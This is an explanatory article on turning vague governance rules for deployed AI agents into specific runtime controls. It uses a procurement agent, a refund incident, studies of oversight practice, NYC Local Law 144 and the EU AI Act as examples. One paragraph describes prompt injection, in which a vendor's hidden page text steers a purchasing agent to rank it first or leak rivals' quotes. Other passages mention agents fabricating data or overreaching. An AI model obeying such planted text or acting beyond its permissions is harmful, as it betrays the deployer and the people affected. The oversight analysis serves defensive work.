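# Specific and vague controls on deployed AI agents

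## What AI agents do and what a control on them is

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent may search a database, write a file, run code and send an email before anyone reads what it has produced. Organisations now use agents for programming, customer service and office administration. An organisation that uses an agent is called the deployer, whether it built the agent or bought it.

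Laws, standards and company policies require deployers to keep their agents safe, overseen and accountable, but these terms leave many details unspecified. An engineer who has to provide "appropriate oversight" still does not know which actions to stop, who should review them, or what happens if that person is unavailable. Much of the practical work of governing agents is settling these details, so that somebody can build and test a mechanism that meets the goal without more effort or expense than the harm justifies.

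### The parts of an agent

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes an AI agent that handles purchasing for a company. It searches the catalogues of approved vendors, retrieves contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders, and writes to vendors or to the colleagues whose approval it needs. We will assume that it can also send the finished order.

An employee asks an AI purchasing agent for twenty office chairs. The model reads the request and writes a short piece of text that names a tool, here the catalogue search, and gives the search terms. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to what the model reads next. The model then requests quotes, checks whether an existing contract gives a discount, and fills in an order, one tool call at a time. Nothing outside the company changes until the software sends the order, at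 which point the company may owe a vendor money.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university, divide a single agent into four parts:

- The **model** interprets the request and works out what to do next.
- The **instructions** are text that sets the agent's role and limits, such as "buy office supplies, and prefer vendors with a current contract".
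- The **tools** connect the model to other systems: the catalogue, the contract database, the ordering system.
- The **memory** holds information for later use, for instance that a certain vendor delivered late in March.

Each part of an agent can fail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, points out that a model may call a tool that does not exist, or call the right tool with the wrong input (two thousand chairs instead of twenty). Memory that persists between sessions can carry one vendor's confidential prices into a conversation with another. Errors can also affect later steps, as in IMDA's example of a model that makes up an inventory figure early in a supply-chain task and then reorders far too much or too little because of it.

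Tools also bring in outside text, which creates a weakness that older purchasing software did not have. The model reads a vendor's product page in much the same way as its own instructions. Prompt injection is text, planted in material an agent reads, that causes the agent to follow someone else's instructions. A dishonest vendor might hide a line on its page telling purchasing agents to rank it first or to forward its competitors' quotes. The vendor doesn't have to break into the company's systems, because the agent fetches the text itself.

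In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA added controls and logs to its list of an agent's core components, alongside the model and the tools. Treating a control as a component is helpful because one can then ask where it sits, what it receives and what it does when it fires. These questions are hard to ask about a paragraph in a policy document.

### Action space and autonomy

How much trouble an agent can cause depends on its action space and its autonomy, which people easily confuse. Its action space is everything it can do with its tools and permissions, and its autonomy is how far it decides its own steps without a person's approval.

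The action space grows with the systems the agent can reach and with what it is allowed to do in them. A procurement agent that can only read catalogues cannot spend anything, but if it also has an ordering tool, it can commit the company to a purchase. If the deployer gives it general control of a computer and a browser, it can do more or less whatever an employee could do at that computer, including things nobody anticipated.

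An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The company might tell the agent to collect three quotes, pick the cheapest that meets the specification, and pass the form to a manager. Or it might ask for some decent chairs and leave the rest to the model. IMDA describes human involvement ranging from a person who reviews every action to one who only observes and perhaps audits the work afterwards.

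An agent can have a lot of autonomy and a small action space, or the reverse. An agent that searches and ranks options all night without supervision, but cannot place orders or send data outside the company, will probably do nothing worse than produce a poor shortlist. An agent that has access to the company's payment account but must wait for a person at every step has a large action space and very little autonomy. A deployer can try to make an agent safer by removing a tool, which shrinks its action space, or by adding approvals, which lowers its autonomy. Approvals leave the action space unchanged, so if they fail, the agent can still misuse every permission it has.

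Least privilege, an old principle in security engineering, means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The procurement agent needs access to supplier contracts but not payroll records. It needs to create orders, but probably not to add new vendors to the approved list, because an agent that can edit the list can get around any rule that depends on it. For agents that act on someone's behalf, IMDA adds a rule of thumb that the person should not be able to grant the agent more authority than they have themselves.

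### How long a task agents can complete

A person can often check each step an AI agent takes in a short task, but the tasks have become long.

The usual measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent can complete at a given success rate, most often 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results for public models in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These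 figures are somewhat uncertain because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a horizon of a working week may leave a reviewer with several days' worth of expert work that it did in a fraction of the time. Such an agent cannot necessarily do every job of that length, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear success criteria and are tidier than most office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

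Agents are hard to oversee because they work too fast for anyone to follow every step, but still fail often enough that somebody should be checking. A manager can read three quotes for the chairs. But if an agent handles several hundred orders a day, checking all of its searches and comparisons would mean the manager was doing the purchasing work the agent took over. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. The deployer then has to choose which actions to restrict, which to check, and which to let through.

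### Objectives, controls, checks and records

Discussions of these choices tend to use "safeguard" for several different things. Koch separates four of them.

A governance objective is a goal set by a law, standard or policy, such as accountability, that does not say how to reach it. A control is a mechanism or procedure that carries out such an objective. A runtime check is one kind of control: it operates while the agent is working, and it allows, blocks, delays or escalates an action. The record is the evidence that a control exists and ran. For two of the rules in Koch's procurement case, the four look roughly like this:

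| | Large purchases | Unknown vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Governance objective | Someone with authority answers for large spending | Money goes only to vendors the company has vetted |
| Control | A person must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000 | Only vendors on the approved list may receive orders |
| Runtime check | Software compares the total with the limit and holds the order until approval arrives | Software looks up the vendor's number and blocks the order if the number is not on the list |
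| Record | The approval, with the requester's identity and the time | A signed log of the lookup, the decision and the order |

The EUR 5,000 limit is Koch's illustration and does not come from any standard. The software holds the order at an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person's decision.

Many controls apply before the agent starts or after it has acted. If the company never gives the agent a login for the payroll system, no later check is needed. A monthly audit reviews orders the agent has already placed. Some controls are prompt instructions, which are limits written in the text given to the model. The model may fail to follow them. Others are system-level controls, which are limits that software outside the model enforces, such as a permission that blocks a tool.

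Confusing objectives, checks and logs has practical consequences. Koch warns that a company that treats an objective as a control may adopt a respected governance framework, pass its reviews, and still run an agent with no meaningful runtime controls. A log by itself records that a bad order went out but does not stop it, though logs are often presented as protection. If a check has no log, nobody can establish after an incident whether it ran. Even a perfect log proves only that the check ran. If someone put a fraudulent vendor on the approved list, the lookup will succeed every time and the log will show no problem.

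### Specific, vague, symbolic and proportionate

A specific control states who or what it binds, which action it covers, when it applies, what happens then, and what record proves it. Under a specific version of the vendor rule, when the procurement agent tries to send a purchase order to a vendor that is not on the approved list, the ordering system blocks the order and logs the attempt. Two engineers working separately from this rule would build nearly the same thing.

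Guidance is vague when each reader must decide what its key terms mean or where its thresholds lie. In Koch's procurement case, for example, supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable and contestable. One reader might take "fair" to mean that the lowest price wins. Another might want small suppliers to get a share of the business, or might worry that a single late delivery counts against a vendor for years. Koch considers the requirement too open-ended to encode safely as an automatic check before each action, and assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. This seems right. Fairness is a reasonable objective, and its vague wording becomes a problem when an engineering team is given it as though it were already a control. A specific control does not have to be automatic either. For example, a named buyer could re-rank twenty of the agent's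 shortlists every quarter and file the differences.

A symbolic control exists on paper or as a routine but does not change what the agent can do. For example, a purchasing handbook might require a manager to review every order, while the ordering tool sends each order at once and emails the manager a copy. A working approval gate can also become symbolic through automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. A manager who has approved three hundred correct orders in a row may well approve the next one without opening it, in which case the agent still waits for approval but a bad order would get through.

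A proportionate control is one whose burden and strictness match the likelihood and severity of the harm it addresses. The EUR 5,000 gate is proportionate if most orders are for paper and toner and a few are for machinery, because it directs the manager's attention to the machinery. In a company whose ordinary order costs EUR 6,000, the same gate would stop nearly everything, and the manager would soon approve orders without reading them. Proportionality also depends on whether a mistake can be undone, so an order that the vendor will cancel free of charge within a day needs less protection than a signed contract.

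A specific control can still permit a great deal. For example, a rule might let a procurement agent send orders of up to EUR 1 million to any vendor in the world, with the ordering system blocking anything larger and logging every order. This rule has all the elements of a specific control, yet it would let the agent bankrupt a small firm in an afternoon. "The agent must avoid risky purchases" sounds more cautious, but it may stop nothing, since its effect depends on what the builder considers risky. The advantage of the precise rule is that people can see how much it permits. A finance director can read "EUR 1 million", object, and have the number changed. Precision makes it possible to build and dispute a control, but whether the control is strict enough for the risk is a separate judgement.

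Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place, even when they are well chosen. If the agent orders the wrong chairs from an approved vendor for EUR 4,800, the vendor check and the spending gate both work as designed and let the order through. Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk in agentic systems even after a deployer has put several controls in place, and IMDA leaves the deployer to decide whether that risk is tolerable. Organisations usually record it in a risk register, a list of recognised risks and the controls assigned to each. In an honest entry for wrong orders, the deployer would note that neither control catches one below the spending limit, and would name the person who decided to accept that.

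## How one vague instruction becomes different safeguards in different teams

Suppose a company's finance, engineering and customer support teams each run an agent under an AI policy that includes the instruction "require human approval for high-impact actions". Real guidance is similarly open to interpretation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that also contains practical advice, recommends that deployers choose whichever mix of oversight modes fits their context, and match the amount of intervention to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. This is sensible advice, but two careful teams could follow it and still build very different safeguards.

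### Three teams and one sentence

The policy doesn't define "high-impact". An "action" might be one payment or a whole day's payments. "Approval" might come before the action or at a weekly review, and the "human" might be a director or whoever is on shift. A team can't build a safeguard until it has settled these points, so each team settles them using what it already knows.

The finance manager already requires a second signature on payments above EUR 10,000, so she applies the same limit to the agent. The engineering lead remembers an outage that followed a bad software release, so he decides that every release to the live system is high-impact. The support manager's agent issues refunds averaging EUR 50, which her human staff have always issued without asking anyone, so she concludes that her agent takes no high-impact actions. None of them is careless. Requiring a manager to sign off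 a EUR 50 refund, for example, would waste the manager's time and keep the customer waiting.

| | Finance | Engineering | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "high-impact" | A single payment above EUR 10,000 | Any release to the live system | Nothing the agent does |
| What the team builds | Payment software holds the payment for a manager | Release software waits for a second engineer | No gate |
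| What the log contains | Amount, payee, approver | Software version, reviewer | Chat transcripts |
| Approvals in the quarter | 12 of 12 | 31 of 31 | 0 of 0 |

At the end of the quarter, a compliance officer adds up the teams' figures and gets 43 high-impact actions and 43 approvals. The support team contributed nothing to either total, and the officer can't tell whether its agent does nothing risky or the team has decided not to count what its agent does. The logs don't help, because they have almost no fields in common.

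Then somebody mistakenly changes the delivery promise on the company's website from five days to three. The support agent reads the page and, over a long weekend, refunds EUR 50 to each of 400 customers whose parcels arrived on the fourth day. The refunds total EUR 20,000, twice the amount at which finance would have stopped a single payment. No person looks at any of them until finance notices at the end of the month.

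Copying finance's limit into the refund tool would not have helped, because every refund was far below EUR 10,000. The gap arose because nobody had decided whether many small actions should count together as one "action". A hold on refunds once the day's total reached EUR 1,000 would have stopped the agent after twenty refunds and brought in a person.

Some of the variation between the teams was harmless, because engineering has no use for a limit in euros and finance doesn't release software. The problem was that support decided the policy didn't cover its agent, and nobody outside the team saw or questioned that decision.

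### Evidence from teams that use agents

There is little direct evidence of how this happens in real organisations. None of the recent studies described here compares the controls that several teams build from the same instruction. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap in research on overseeing AI, most of which is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks, and so has little contact with practice.

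The study closest to the three-team case is *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), which covers eleven teams in one software organisation. One set of notes describes a recurring automated workflow but does not consistently state which action the team delegated, where approval happens, or when a person steps in. On one questionnaire, 32 of 33 respondents said that their agent could do at least one of three things: edit files, run commands, or open changes for review. A different form worded the question about execution and human control differently, so the study reports the two sets of answers separately. These records are not enough to compare the teams' approval gates, so the study does not establish that the gates differ.

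There is somewhat better evidence that organisations differ in how much guidance they give. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 50 software practitioners about AI coding tools, including agents. Twenty-four reported clear organisational guidelines, while 23 reported only informal arrangements or no monitoring. Eight said that responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. Five practitioners interviewed for the paper described quite different safeguards. One wanted automatic code checks to enforce any rule that mattered. Another had developers watch the agent step by step and interrupt it when it drifted. He also accepted much less scrutiny for a short-lived prototype than for a database migration, where he wanted someone to understand every statement. The respondents all came from one Swiss institution's alumni network,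 nobody had piloted the questionnaire, and one of the five interviewees later became a co-author, so the numbers are indicative at best.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) examines how individual developers respond when an agent asks for permission. It draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half of the 107 (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, but they disagreed about actions that can do damage. For example, 56.1% would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine, and 23.4% would never let it delete files. So developers agree about which actions are harmless but not about which are serious, and people need to agree on the latter to interpret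 a phrase like "high-impact" the same way. The answers are self-reported, come from a convenience sample, and concern personal habits, so they can't show what a team does once its employer has issued a rule.

Much of the remaining evidence suggests many employers have issued no such rule. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), an interview study, found few organisations with AI-specific logging or oversight requirements, and only one interviewee could name an AI governance body with formal authority. TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice* cites a 2026 survey of 206 organisations, 7% of which had policies specific to agents. R Systems, one of the firms behind the survey, sells AI software and gains if companies feel unprepared. The article also quotes Michael Privat, an executive at a healthcare administration company,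 as saying "Everyone is improvising." When he asks whether engineering, legal, compliance or production is responsible for governing agents, most organisations tell him all of them are.

An audit of New York's state government comes closer to the three-team case, though it concerned AI systems in general and mostly predates agents. In 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli examined four agencies that worked under a single state AI policy. According to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025), a local news report, the policy was brief and agencies largely had to interpret their responsibilities alone. An opinion piece in Finger Lakes Daily News recounts that one agency told the auditors it did not use AI because it did not think facial recognition was AI, even though its system met the state's definition. As in the refund case, the agency had a policy that covered its system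 but had concluded that there was nothing to govern. Another agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice recognition software it used to confirm people's identities. The state has since updated its policy, and agencies must now assess risks, assign a person to oversee decisions that affect the public, and document the results.

### A law whose readers decide whether it applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is a better-documented example. It covers automated tools that screen job applicants or help choose people for promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. These tools mostly score and rank people and are not agents, but the law shows what happens when employers decide for themselves whether a requirement applies to them.

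A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first gives the score 60% of the weight in its decision and the interview 40%, while the second does the reverse. The first employer needs an audit and the second probably does not, but only the employers know what weights they use.

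*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how employers responded to the law. In late 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

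The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit may not all have broken the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have used one in a way the definition didn't cover, and some may have hidden the report somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where a missing audit is not evidence of a violation because an outsider does not know who needed one. The compliance officer in the invented company has the same problem with support's "0 of 0". The study's sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

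The audits that employers did publish were hard to compare. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in 44 reports. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours. The reports were a mix of web pages, documents and slide presentations. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier record. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the researchers showed that a tool could appear to pass a common test for discrimination but fail it once they accounted for those applicants.

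Parts of this law are very specific. It sets out how to calculate an impact ratio, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Two auditors with the same data would get the same number. But this precision does little good, because the law sets no minimum ratio and no common format, and it leaves the employer to judge whether to calculate anything at all.

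Enforcement did not close the gap. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, which misrouted 75% of them. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to search for violations that nobody had complained about.

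Vague wording is only part of the explanation. The auditors found that the department used neither its enforcement workbook nor the city technical experts available to it. Employers also have a financial reason to stay quiet, since a low impact ratio could help someone sue them. In a companion study to Wright and colleagues' work, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Discretion over scope made that silence hard to challenge, but an employer with something to hide might have stayed silent under a clearer law too.

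### Does clearer wording change what people do?

The evidence so far shows that people read requirements differently, but it can't show that better wording would have changed their behaviour. One software development experiment is relevant here, though less directly than people sometimes assume.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) studied 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and then faced 11 short dilemmas, with two possible actions and an "unsure" option for each. About half were told that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large professional association for computing, was central to the company's culture, and they saw a brief version of it. The others were told only that the company had strong ethical standards.

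The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. One dilemma involved taking company data home on a personal hard drive to keep working. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to take the data, as did 6 of the 56 who had not. The result also held among only those students who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

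This is good evidence that showing developers a code of ethics for a few minutes has little effect. It is weaker evidence for specific controls, because the experiment only compared a general code with an even more general statement about ethical standards. It would have been more informative with a third group given an instruction such as "company data may not leave company devices". The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and samples of this size could miss a small effect. Another result suggests that concrete examples may help. None of the 19 students who recognised a dilemma from Volkswagen's emissions scandal said they would write the cheating software, while some of the others said they would. But students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

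Medicine provides a more direct comparison. The health psychologists Susan Michie and Marie Johnston argued in *Changing clinical behaviour by making guidelines specific* (2004) that clinicians are more likely to follow a guideline that specifies who should do what, when, where and how. They drew on a 1998 study in which Richard Grol and colleagues tracked nearly 13,000 decisions by 61 Dutch general practitioners. The doctors followed clear recommendations in 67% of the relevant decisions and vague ones in 36%.

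The gap is large, but nobody randomised the wording. Guideline writers may be vague precisely where the evidence is weak or doctors disagree. If so, rewriting the sentence would close only part of the gap. It is also harder to judge whether a doctor has followed a vague recommendation, and following a guideline does not necessarily make a patient better. Even so, this is the strongest comparison here because it covers what working professionals did in real consultations. It supports writing down who does what and when. It is much weaker evidence about software, where a gate can hold a payment whether or not anyone remembers the guideline.

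### Symbolic compliance

Vague wording can also lead an organisation to do a lot of work that provides very little protection. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how this happened with American civil rights legislation. Her paper *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used data on 346 organisations to examine how they responded to laws that banned discrimination at work without making clear how employers should comply.

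In Edelman's account, an employer faces a broad legal duty and some risk of being sued, but doesn't know what would satisfy a court. So it creates something visible, such as an equal opportunity office, an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure. Other employers copy it, and personnel professionals come to regard it as the normal way to comply. Over time, people start to treat having such a structure as evidence that the employer is fair. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges did this too, accepting these structures as signs of compliance without looking hard at whether they worked.

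The same thing could easily happen in the company that lost EUR 20,000. The directors might set up an AI oversight committee that meets monthly, approves principles and reviews a dashboard. If the committee has no power over the refund tool, the agent can still do what it did before. The control would be symbolic, although it would give the company a better answer for an auditor. Nobody needs to have acted in bad faith, since the committee members may work hard and sincerely believe that they are supervising the agent.

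Edelman did not claim that such structures are always ineffective. An equal opportunity officer can change how a company hires, and employees can use a grievance procedure to force a real decision. Safeguards are easier to test on an agent than in a workplace, because someone can ask the support agent, in a test environment, to issue 400 refunds and see whether anything stops it.

### The case for general wording

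One reason people write vague instructions, despite the trouble they cause, is that specific rules take more work to write. The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide in advance what the law permits. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, drivers have to predict what a court would accept, and the court decides afterwards. Standards are usually easier to write than rules, but they take more work each time someone has to interpret them. Rules therefore tend to make sense for situations that come up often, and standards for situations that are rare or vary a lot.

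Suppose the support team needs 40 hours to agree on and write a refund rule, and without one a person needs 20 minutes to judge each doubtful case. After 120 cases, the rule will have saved as much time as it took to write. An agent that issues hundreds of refunds a week could reach that number within days. A rule for refunds to the estate of a customer who dies during a dispute might never save that much time, and the team would do better to name someone to decide those cases. Kaplow was not writing about AI agents, but his argument suggests that organisations using them have more reason to write rules, because agents repeat the same kinds of action so often.

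Specific rules also go out of date. Khoo and colleagues, who wrote the Singaporean risk framework, warn that prescribing controls for each individual tool would produce controls that are obsolete, inconsistent and too restrictive. Several competing products let an agent search the web, so a company that writes rules product by product could end up with different limits on the same activity, and it would have no rule for a new product. Conversely, one connector to a code repository can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code, and a single rule for that connector will be too strict for reading or too loose for committing. Khoo and colleagues prefer to attach controls to what the agent can do, whichever product it uses.

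This is a strong objection to rules that name particular products, but it doesn't support going back to "high-impact actions". The rule "hold refunds once the day's total reaches EUR 1,000" names no product, so it would still work if the company changed payment provider. It would need revision if prices doubled or the company started selling furniture.

Precise rules also encourage people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose. If the finance agent needs approval only above EUR 10,000, an employee in a hurry can ask it to pay an EUR 18,000 invoice in two parts. The New York audits raise a similar worry. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators tend to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors in the companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Selective publication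 is a plausible explanation, though the researchers could not prove it.

People may also be bad at writing rules for events they have not yet seen. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than having them approve each action or having another model review it. But when participants reviewed actions one at a time, they explicitly approved most of those that overreached. The experiment is evidence that written rules are not always better than judgements on the spot, but it gives little reason to rely on such judgements either.

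### Keeping the objective general and the controls specific

Most of these objections are weaker if the organisation keeps its objective general and makes only the controls specific. The policy can still refer to high-impact actions, while the refund tool has a daily limit that the support team can change without rewriting the policy. Koch and Wellbrock (2026) reach a similar position in *Beyond Task Success* after reviewing 24 sources on agents, including official standards. They argue that the standards clarify what organisations should govern but leave open where software should check an approval threshold or how it should block an unsafe tool call, so somebody has to translate the obligation into a technical control. Koch and Wellbrock leave requirements that depend on contested values to human reviewers, as Koch does with fair supplier ranking.

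The idea is older than AI agents. The preamble to the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* warns that aspirations without details "can become high sounding but empty", and that details without aspirations can become legalistic and tedious.

But the division of labour does not by itself fix the problem in the three-team example. The company already had a general objective, and two of its teams already had specific controls. Support had, in a sense, also translated the objective, but it had produced no controls. Local Law 144 had the same weakness. It combined a broad aim, less bias in hiring, with an exact calculation, but employers could still decide that the law did not apply to them.

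So the company also needs to be specific about scope. It could require each team to list every kind of action its agent takes that changes something outside the conversation, with the number of actions and their total value each month. The support manager would have to write something like "refunds: 1,500 a month, EUR 75,000". She might still argue, correctly, that no single refund deserves a manager's attention, but the compliance officer would see that an agent was paying out EUR 75,000 a month without review, and could refuse to accept an empty entry under "controls". The list takes a few hours to make, and it doesn't force finance and engineering to adopt the same threshold.

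Nobody appears to have measured whether organisations that work this way have fewer incidents than those that circulate a policy and let their teams do the rest. The evidence from medicine makes it plausible that clear instructions help, and the New York cases show what can go wrong when each organisation sets its own scope, but neither tests the combined approach.

The company still needs the general instruction once the controls exist. Refunds of EUR 75,000 a month come to about EUR 2,500 a day, so a daily limit of EUR 1,000 would hold up ordinary refunds on a typical day. The support manager will ask for a higher limit, and EUR 3,000 may be reasonable. Whoever answers her can't decide from the existing limit alone and has to go back to what the company meant by a high-impact action, this time with the refund figures available.

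## What laws, standards and official guidance require of organisations that deploy agents

Deployers also receive general instructions from outside, which vary widely in legal force. The EU AI Act is a law, and deployers that breach their duties under it can face fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is advice, as are Singapore's framework and the list of agent security risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. All of them leave much the same questions about how to supervise an agent unanswered.

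### How to read an official text

Suppose a company in Germany buys an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails rejections to those at the bottom. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the company, as the deployer, to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

The company should first check that this sentence applies to both the company and the agent. The Act separates providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. The company bought the agent, so it is a deployer. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the sentence covers the agent too.

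The next step is to mark each word that two careful readers could interpret differently. "Authority" might mean that a recruiter can reverse one rejection, or that she can switch the agent off in the middle of a hiring round. "Oversight" might mean reading every rejection before it goes out, or looking at twenty of them on a Friday. It also helps to look for what the sentence leaves out. It sets no limit on applications per recruiter, so one person could be responsible for 5,000. It also doesn't mention a record, though a later paragraph of the same article does.

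How binding a document is also depends on its verbs. "Shall" in an EU regulation creates a duty, while Singapore's framework mostly lists what organisations "should consider", so a company can consider an approval gate and decide against it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act never uses the term "AI agent", but it defines an AI system broadly enough to include one. It also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. Most of its oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

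The hiring agent is therefore high-risk, while an agent that buys office chairs or refunds late parcels probably isn't, even if it could cost the company far more money. The high-risk rules protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not the deployer's finances. A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk despite working in a listed area, for instance because it only sorts applications into folders. The provider must document that conclusion, but it makes the decision itself, much as employers in New York City decided for themselves whether the bias audit law applied to them.

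The high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes as a simplification of the rules. The amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems in the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery to 2 August 2028. For most deployers of agents, this delay is the most important change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) counts eight changes in all, including new banned uses and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office.

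Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems, and that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. So the German company has to take steps to help its recruiters understand the agent, but the Act doesn't specify how many hours of training they need or what they should be able to do afterwards.

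Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for the whole life of the system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, evaluate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, adopt measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider must also judge the residual risk "acceptable", but the Act gives no measure of acceptability. The hiring agent's vendor might decide that wrongly rejecting one qualified candidate in a hundred is acceptable. The company that buys the agent inherits this judgement and should ask the vendor what it was.

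Article 14 also binds the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to implement, and they must match the system's risk, autonomy and context.

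If a recruiter presses the stop button after the hiring agent has sent 200 of 400 rejection emails, the company has to decide whether halting the remaining emails is enough for a safe state, or whether somebody must also write to the first 200 candidates. A stop button doesn't raise this question for software that only produces a score.

One paragraph of Article 14 is much more exact. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people. Together, these rules come close to a complete specific control because they fix the action, the condition, the people and the record, but they leave open how carefully each person must check the match. Lawmakers could be this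 precise because they were regulating one narrow use that worried them a great deal.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers, follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, which is one of the few numbers a deployer can copy directly into a control.

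None of these three articles specifies which tools or data an agent may access. If the hiring agent can also open payroll records, any rule against that would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously data protection law or the provider's instructions.

### Why the Act leaves terms open, and who is meant to fill them

The same articles have to work for exam scoring, power grids and border control, so a single limit on something like how long a reviewer may take would be wrong nearly everywhere. Even one product can need different oversight in different settings. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) discusses an argument by Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the US drug regulator. An agent that adjusts blood pressure medication might deserve a patient's trust when the patient's own doctor has recommended it, but may not deserve the same trust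 when a company offers it to anyone. Sharfstein wants regulators to look at the conditions of use, which a legislator can't list in advance.

There is probably a political reason too, since 27 governments and a parliament can agree more easily on the word "appropriate" than on a number.

EU product legislation has long stated the essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies, which can revise it without amending the law. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that it meets those requirements.

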